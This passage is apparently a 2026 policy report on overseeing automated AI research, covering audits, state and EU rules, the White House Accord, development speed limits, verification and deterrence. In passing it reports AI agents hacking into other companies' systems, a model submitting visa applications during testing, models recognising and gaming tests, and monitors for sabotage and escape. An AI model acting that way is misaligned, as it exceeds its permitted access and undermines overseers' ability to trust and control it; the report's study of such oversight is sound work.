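Reports give the weakest kind of access because the company writes them. Chan and colleagues also suggest two stronger requirements. Outsiders could evaluate AI systems before a company's own staff use them, or auditors and supervisors could work permanently inside certain companies.

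An evaluation before internal deployment could catch a dangerous system before it starts work on its successor. But internal systems often have no launch date. Staff may try a model on small tasks, connect it to more tools, and depend on it a few weeks later. A regulator would have to decide which of these steps counts as deployment, and how much a model can change before it needs another test. Models also increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A two-week delay for evaluation would hardly affect a company that upgrades its research systems every six months, but it would hold back one that could otherwise improve them every few days, possibly to everyone else's benefit.

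Resident auditors could examine a company's work before a launch. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept examiners inside the largest ones. Chan and colleagues name both agencies as models but do not explain how their methods would apply to AI. Presumably a resident auditor could watch what the agents do, attend the meetings that approve training runs, and ask questions the same day.

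Automated AI research has no agreed operating limits, which makes it harder to inspect in one respect than a nuclear reactor, where inspectors know which readings are dangerous. Supervisors also have to act on what they find. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but did not make it fix them quickly enough.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what auditors would need. Bengio, Mindermann and Sastry worked on both this paper and the warning. The paper recommends that auditors interview staff and examine the whole company, including AI systems it never releases, its allocation of compute and its records of safety decisions.

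Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, based on how much confidence an audit can give. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, with auditors seeing more private information and relying less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a company determined to deceive its auditors might well succeed today.

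An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as management, and return after a major release or serious incident. Automatic monitoring would cover systems that change quickly. This approach would suit an intelligence explosion much better than an annual inspection would.

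### What the law already covers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with internal use to some extent. The EU code sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act. The table summarises how Kwon and Casper interpreted all three in January 2026.

| Rules | Internal use | Incidents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments every quarter | Report within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" internal use; no register of developers |
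| RAISE Act | The same summaries, plus registration every two years | Report within 72 hours | No definition of "extensive" internal use; no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU code | Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Report serious incidents at any stage | Companies judge which changes are important enough for a new assessment |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of users or the importance of the work. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check them.

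Companies also set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The next quarterly summary should reveal some of this, but a quarter would be a long time to wait during an intelligence explosion.

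The EU's position is less clear. Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Act covers most working internal models, because a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Yet they also conclude that regulators would see only a high-level description of safety procedures for purely internal models, because the detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the line between internal use and placing a model on the market was still untested when they wrote.

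A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would give officials much deeper access. The Department of Energy could demand a company's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask one that never releases its system. The bill would forbid companies to deploy a system without complying, but it counts a system as deployed only when people outside the company are given access.

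In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still considered the mandatory reporting rules inadequate because the rules either covered internal AI research poorly or did not specify which indicators companies must report.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after the warning, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The administration was under pressure because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the Accord as Washington's response to such safety failures.

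*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

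The Accord creates no legal duties, though it allows for later laws. Trump called it morally binding. Basu reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

The administration's AI task force then told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the task force's first "action".

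On 3 December the task force met the six companies to set deadlines, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

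The dates are in an awkward order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they are required to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check, and the board committees may meet before any audit is complete.

Chan and colleagues asked for outside auditors, among other things, and six companies are supposed to have them within weeks. If the auditors get good access, that will be a substantial improvement. The task force has demanded incident reports, which are also on the September list.

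Otherwise, the Accord's controls mostly concern what models can do and whether they stay within their limits, while Chan and colleagues also want to know how much of the research AI does and how fast it is improving. An auditor could find every control in order at a company whose research had just sped up tenfold. The audit results go to the company's own board, with no general duty to send them to the government. The four layers don't include resident inspectors or outside evaluation before internal deployment.

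### Secrets, conflicts of interest and gaming

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A breakdown of compute use reveals how large a company's resources are and what it is working on, and rivals could obtain it through a security breach or a public records request. These risks are a stronger argument against publishing the information than against showing it to regulators, who already receive confidential information from banks, drug makers and nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises under strict non-disclosure agreements. AI systems could also summarise records that nobody outside the company may see, although the auditors would then have to trust the summaries.

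The auditors' independence is a more serious worry. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, who may go easy on them in the hope of repeat business. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. Companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the auditors.

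They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Government inspectors don't depend on a company's fees, but they may lack the expertise, and many of the people who have it work for the companies.

Detailed reporting would cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Chan and colleagues would limit the stronger requirements to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. The expense also depends on the metric. Companies can calculate their capital share from accounts they already keep, but software to detect sabotage by AI takes a lot of engineering and compute.

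As passed, SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its AI only for research. A threshold based on what a developer's AI can do would cover that laboratory, but as AI gets cheaper, it would also cover more small firms each year unless regulators kept raising it.

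Companies could also game the measurements. If high automation brings stricter rules, a company might record AI-led work as collaboration, or train its models to do well on a familiar safety test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own tests. Several measures are also harder to manipulate than one. A company that understated AI's share of the research would still have to explain why its internal agents were using more compute and why its researchers spent most of the day reviewing AI's work. Compute records are especially useful because companies need accurate ones to plan and pay for their data centres.

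If a company's records are false, its employees may be the only reliable source. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices false figures but doesn't have that responsibility may not be protected. Automation will also leave fewer potential witnesses, since a company whose AI systems do most of the research needs fewer people who know what the research involves.

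## How could development be slowed or steered, and society prepared?

Inspection helps only if a government can act on the findings. Chan and colleagues list ways to slow AI research, direct it towards safer and more useful work, and keep countries from fighting over it. They also list ways to prepare for living through an intelligence explosion if nobody stops it. They give most of these measures a sentence or two and leave the details to others.

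### Safety conditions and pauses

A government could let a company continue developing AI only if it meets certain conditions. Before starting a new training run or giving more freedom to the AI systems that do its research, the company might have to show that it monitors those systems well enough to catch sabotage. It might also have to consult people outside the company. It would have to run some tests on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the internet, so that AI systems can't escape and thieves can't copy them remotely.

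OpenAI imposed similar conditions on itself after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job and restarted those that met the new security rules.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automatic detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. A rival that skipped it could do a fifth more of that work on the same chips, which is a good reason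 to require such monitoring of every developer.

Chan and colleagues want governments, data-centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways of pausing particular research workloads. This would do less damage than switching off a whole data centre that also serves hospitals and banks. OpenAI's staff knew what each job was for, but an operator who rents out machines can usually see only how many chips a customer uses and how much electricity they draw, not what they are computing. Automated research consists largely of AI agents writing and running code, which looks from outside much like customers using a coding product, so companies would have to label their workloads and inspectors would have to check the labels.

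### How would anyone measure a speed limit?

Limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period requires a unit of capability, and the authors don't have a good one. They write in their supplement that it is unclear how to weigh making AI cheaper against making it more capable.

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to measure. A law could cap the size of training runs or limit how much it can grow each year. That would slow today's progress, much of which comes from adding chips. But a software-driven intelligence explosion would happen on a roughly constant stock of chips, so a company could go through the whole explosion without breaking such a law.

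Test scores are a more direct measure of what a model can do. A law could limit how many points a year a company's models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a company can't be sure of a model's score until it has trained the model, and the limit would give it a reason to make the model do badly on the tests. An average over many tests can also rise slowly while one important skill, such as AI research, improves quickly.

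A regulator could instead compare the pace of progress with an earlier pace. Anthropic's own policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling, according to the company blog SmarterX. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is just below a doubling, but its range is so wide that a regulator enforcing such a limit could not have told whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a limit that avoids much of this difficulty. A law would require companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

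Ord showed that AI capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds of the feedback loop shrink towards zero length, and a compulsory wait prevents that. The growth model gives a rough idea of how much a wait might slow earlier progress. In the published example, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, or about 137 days. If every doubling takes one new model, and work on the next model can't begin until the wait is over, no doubling can be shorter than the wait.

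| Length of wait | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9.8 times |
| 60 days | 2.3 times |
| 90 days | 1.5 times |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's 14 days would allow almost exactly the pace in the paper's best-known figure, a year's progress in about five weeks, but Amodei's 60 to 90 days would not.

Any wait would be less strict than the table implies. The previous model could continue the research during the wait, and a company could put more improvements into each new model or make many small updates that each fall short of "significantly more capable". Anthropic will still use its new models for safety and security work during the 14 days, and someone has to decide which work qualifies. But an inspector can check a date and a list of permitted uses much more easily than a rate of progress.

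### What the companies have done

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, Quartz reported. Amodei signed the July employees' statement, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. In an interview published the same day, though, Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

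On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

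Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that others did not. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should ensure its own safety, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Altman said progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be.

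OpenAI had already slowed some of its work. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. That pause had ended by 18 August, when OpenAI announced it, but the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Stan wrote on 28 September that the company had paused training of its most capable models, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, more accurately described a pause in "some aspects" of training.

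On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Sixteen days seems too short to restart a huge run, finish it and test the result, so the run on hold was probably meant for later work. It is unclear whether that run has resumed.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said that no safety incident was behind the decision. It is also moving more than 100 people into safety work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

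Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". That is fair, because the leading American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require.

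The gap between 14 days and 60 is easier to understand as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made in July. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but it gains by continuing regardless of what the others do. The companies can't simply sign a contract to slow down, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support.

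### What a slowdown could cost

Slower progress could lead to more deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a treatment that would end those deaths arrived a year later, about that many more people would die. Delaying AI by a year would probably delay such a treatment by less than a year, since trials and manufacturing take time anyway, but the death toll could still be enormous.

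A country that slows down might also lose its lead. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, and he thinks the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that. The United States could stay ahead after one such delay, but not if it delayed every new model, unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would probably lengthen the lead but might make China less willing to cooperate.

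Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. If officials decide case by case whether a company's monitoring is adequate, they can approve a friendly company in a week and keep its rival waiting for three months. During an intelligence explosion, that delay could leave the rival too far behind to catch up. Published standards, equal deadlines and a right of appeal to the courts would make favouritism harder.

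Companies could abuse the rules too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the pace when Anthropic is winning the race. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their call was either an attempt to have regulation written in their favour or an election stunt. Anthropic's delay partly answers Sacks, but it doesn't address Karpf's objection to Amodei's influence.

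Amodei's proposal includes some protection against weak or captured federal rules. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied with the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. Anthropic's safety standards are meant to lead other companies to raise theirs, but he considers even Anthropic's woefully inadequate.

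### Paying for neglected research

Governments can also change what AI companies work on. Chan and colleagues suggest that if companies have too little reason to pursue safety research and useful applications, such as treatments for neglected diseases, governments could support this work with tax incentives, grants of compute, prizes and *advance market commitments*.

In an advance market commitment, buyers promise before a product exists that they will pay for it if it meets a set standard. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers received about $7 for each early dose and agreed to sell later doses to poor countries for no more than $3.50. A similar promise could give an AI company a reason to have its automated researchers work on a disease whose victims can't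 pay.

This works less well for AI safety, because there is no agreed test of whether a system is safe. A prize for the best score would have paid in full for the Claude agents' method of supervising stronger models, even though the method did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells.

Tax credits and compute grants avoid this problem because they support the work rather than the result. But a company could describe ordinary product research as safety research to claim a credit. Giving compute directly to universities and independent laboratories would make such relabeling harder, and would help researchers who can't otherwise afford experiments on large models.

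### Keeping the race from becoming a war

If a swarm of AI agents from one country attacked another country's power grid, the victim would have to decide quickly whether the other government had ordered the attack or lost control of the agents. An arrangement for sharing information about incidents would let the two governments talk before either retaliated, although one of them might lie. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. Chan and colleagues also want countries to agree to report early signs of an intelligence explosion.

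War games could show where such arrangements fail. In these games, officials act as leaders of rival countries and AI companies during an imaginary intelligence explosion. They might discover that two agencies each thought the other had the power to shut down a data centre. The players know that nobody will die, so the games are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting what leaders would do.

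Chan and colleagues also ask countries to clarify whether and how they would deter others from rapidly expanding automated AI research. They cite *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), who argue that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. The state might begin with spying and covert cyber attacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They want states to spell out the steps of escalation and to build data centres far from cities.

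The main criticism is that an AI project gives rivals no clear signal to respond to. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas this proposal requires a state to strike first, based on what it believes about a rival's research. METR's evaluators could not measure the pace of progress precisely from inside Anthropic, and foreign spies would usually know less. A software-driven explosion also doesn't need new buildings that a satellite could photograph. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and the victim of an attack might retaliate or move its research somewhere secret.

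RAND lists whether rival programmes can be suppressed among its five main uncertainties, according to Clark's summary. In RAND's version of deterrence, the United States would also halt its own frontier development above certain thresholds. That seems essential, since a rival has little reason to accept limits from a country that ignores them itself. It also makes deterrence more like an agreement, which both sides would need to be able to verify.

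### Checking that a rival has kept its word

*Verifying international agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods are meant for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

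Suppose two countries agree to run only AI systems that inspectors have approved. A monitoring device could record a digital fingerprint of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would then pick a few records at random and repeat those calculations in a secure building that both sides trust. Matching fingerprints would show that the chips had done what their owner declared. The inspectors would not have to remove the model or see how it works. Devices can't cover a hidden data centre, so whistleblowers would still matter.

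Several imperfect methods can work well together. If each of the six has an even chance of detecting a violation, and the chances are independent, all six will miss it only one time in 64. If each has a 20% chance, all six will miss it about a quarter of the time. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a government that terrifies its engineers can defeat all the methods that rely on people at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs testing against determined cheats, and that governments could abuse it without safeguards.

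An intelligence explosion would make verification harder as it went on. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. In the growth model's example, software becomes about 320 times better in 17 months. If all of that improvement made training more efficient, a similar run would need only about 300 chips, far fewer than these methods cover. Countries would have to begin inspections while dangerous research still needed large data centres.

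Inspectors would also have to distinguish automated research from ordinary use of AI. Counting the chips used for training would not be enough, because that would leave out the chips used to run millions of AI researchers.

### Preparing to live through it

Emergency plans are among the cheapest preparations. Chan and colleagues want governments to have plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. A plan for loss of control might set out who can order a data centre to shut down, how to reach operators abroad, and how officials will communicate if they can't trust their computers. Chan and colleagues also want governments to find safe ways to use AI in their own work so that they can respond faster.

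The 22 authors suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law. One of them, Christoph Winter, set out this idea with Cullen O'Keefe and others in *Law-Following AI* (2025). An AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide when they refuse such orders. Governments could start by buying only AI agents designed this way.

But the law is often unclear, so an agent would need to know when to refuse and when to ask a person. The safeguard would also be weak against a ruler who controls the legislature and can change the law first.

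Citizens would need capable AI to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state. A newspaper might use it to search thousands of official decisions for signs of illegal surveillance. They would need it quickly, because even a model a few months old would be far out of date during an intelligence explosion. This need conflicts with some forms of caution. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes misuse harder but also widens the gap in access between its staff and everyone else. Early access for vetted journalists, courts and watchdogs would reduce the conflict, though someone would have to choose them.

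Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical countermeasures against biological attacks. Vaccines can already be designed quickly, so the most useful spending is probably on things that must exist before an outbreak, such as spare factories, stocks of protective equipment and drugs that work against many viruses.

### Paris, the United Nations and Manchester

After the warning, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

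On the 30th, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The table compares what each initiative's backers announced it would include.

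| | Paris Call | Guterres's framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | Alerts about serious incidents | Not specified | Disclosure of risks and incidents |
| Outside checks | Testing "where appropriate" | Independent oversight | Independent checks |
| Steering towards beneficial uses | Not included | Not specified | Included, without details |
| Participants | France, Canada and four other countries; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies | Meant for all countries | Proposed to the G20 |

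None of the three announcements included a limit on how fast capabilities may rise, a power to pause particular workloads, a way to verify a slowdown, or a policy on deterrence. Amodei's draft principles include a limit on how fast capabilities may rise, but they are one company's proposal for an American law.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The G20 includes both countries, so Burnham's plan could reach the governments that matter most, but either could also block it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 fails to agree, Britain could reach the end of 2027 without international principles or its own AI law.

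## How much weight do the signatures carry?

Few of the officials who would have to decide on such measures can check a growth model themselves or see what happens inside OpenAI. Many will judge the warning by who signed it, and the headlines about "godfathers" encouraged this. The signatures deserve some weight, but more for some claims than for others.

### What the authors are in a position to know

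Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark can see systems that outsiders can't. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI said it was holding back a model even more powerful than those it had just launched, according to The Jerusalem Post. As the company's chief scientist, Pachocki presumably knew what that model could do. If he had seen automated research stall in OpenAI's unreleased systems, he would have had a good reason not to sign.

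But the paper reviews public evidence and includes none of this private knowledge. Readers learn only that two well-informed people were willing to sign a cautious text. Someone could sign a paper saying that automation "could" trigger an intelligence explosion whether they thought the chance was 5% or 80%.

The three Turing Award winners know as much as anyone about how machines learn, which helps in judging whether AI systems could acquire a researcher's skills. It helps much less in judging whether a growing AI workforce would more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, which is a question about the economics of innovation. Knowing how machines learn also doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Yoshua Bengio admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years and realised how far the field had advanced only when ChatGPT came out.

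The most relevant expertise belongs to less famous authors. Anton Korinek is an economist, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have worked on this exact question. Chan and colleagues also thank Anson Ho, Tom Cunningham and Cheryl Wu for feedback. These three helped produce several of the estimates in the paper and would probably have noticed if the paper had misreported their work.

The 22 signatures carry much less weight than 22 independent judgements would, because the signatories come from a small circle. Signatories wrote or co-wrote at least 16 of the warning's 92 references, and OpenAI or Anthropic published more than a dozen others. Prominent sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Ramez Naam did not sign.

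Other insiders have made similar warnings, sometimes at personal sacrifice. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, contrasted this with earlier resignations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

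The non-profit Palisade Research also collected video statements from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Employees have little to gain at work by complaining publicly about their employer, which makes these statements more credible. But Palisade campaigns on AI safety and recorded people who wanted to speak, so the videos can't show how common such fears are.

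### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a rough idea of what a wider group thinks. It is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025, with the 25 researchers who agreed out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

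Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because they thought it would speed up all the other dangers. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, including some that would require a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers all said they discussed the subject regularly at work, with encouragement from their superiors. One participant said that raising it in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

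The participants explained this divide in several ways. Company researchers have watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Academics are used to unfulfilled promises about AI, and their profession rewards criticism. Widespread belief within OpenAI in an intelligence explosion is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and so is widespread doubt in a university department.

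One insider's forecast proved too cautious. A researcher at a frontier AI company planned on time horizons doubling every four months, and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. However, this is only one forecast, and it concerns a benchmark of software tasks, where AI has improved fastest.

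The participants disagreed about *red lines*, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Enforcing one could require very intrusive surveillance. Governments could also set a limit too early and block useful work, or set it too late for it to have any effect. Limits on how fast capabilities may rise, which Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider, would face similar problems.

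Transparency was more popular. Participants suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and giving outsiders more knowledge of how companies use AI internally. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures, but they report only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Both statements can be true, since a person can want transparency and fixed limits. These findings give some support to Chan and colleagues' decision to make visibility their first priority.

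The 25 participants were not a representative sample, so "20 of 25" does not mean 80% of AI researchers. Most of those invited did not take part, and people who find the subject silly had little reason to give up an hour. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from the AI safety training programme that funded the study. Severin Field alone developed the themes, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also predate nearly all the evidence from 2026.

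### Does the warning suit the companies?

Without accusing anyone of lying, critics can make a strong case that warnings like this serve the companies. If AI systems are about to take over AI research, the companies that own them will soon have something extraordinarily valuable. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement, which Clark co-wrote, appeared only days after the company reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The sale in November raised more than $81 billion and initially valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

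Regulation could help the leading companies too, because they can afford auditors and lawyers that a newcomer can't. And if the danger is that the wrong people will build superintelligence first, people could easily conclude that the right ones should hurry. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that people should take an earlier warning from Anthropic seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

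The companies have given critics some grounds for this suspicion. In July the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States, Semafor reported. That month, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) said that some of the measures under consideration might help the two companies compete for advantage but would do very little to govern what AI can do. The think tank found China's own proposals similarly competitive.

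Anthropic has described Chinese leadership in AI as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. A critic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma because it appeals to knowledge that only insiders have. It is fair to have the same worry about any claim that originates inside a closed company.

Chan and colleagues have a good answer, at least about their own paper. They want governments to consider putting independent auditors or supervisors inside these same companies, with the heaviest requirements for those at the frontier, and they want countries to negotiate agreements. By contrast, American technology companies have used the race with China to head off regulation since at least 2018, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

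The signatures only partly show what AI companies want, because a personal signature doesn't commit the signer's employer to anything. OpenAI can employ a chief scientist who wants on-site supervisors and still oppose a law requiring them. Companies' lobbying would be better evidence of their positions.

Only four of the 22 authors list a post at an AI company, and a fifth, Dawn Song, also works for Meta, so commercial interest can't explain all the signatures. But the academics and non-profits aren't neutral either. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. In October the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work, and Bengio hopes to secure billions more. Research groups that specialise in AI risk also get more attention when people worry about it. None of this suggests that anyone is insincere.

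### Warning about it while building it

Other critics believe the warning and ask why some of its authors are still building the technology. One of them is Bengio, a co-author. On 8 October, ten days after the paper came out, his *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) called on safety-minded researchers to quit.

Bengio grants that people have real reasons to stay at the AI companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He does not expect governments to regulate in time. He also rejects the argument that the United States must beat China, or that one American company must beat another. He writes that each company claims only it would use the technology morally, and that these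 claims can't all be true.

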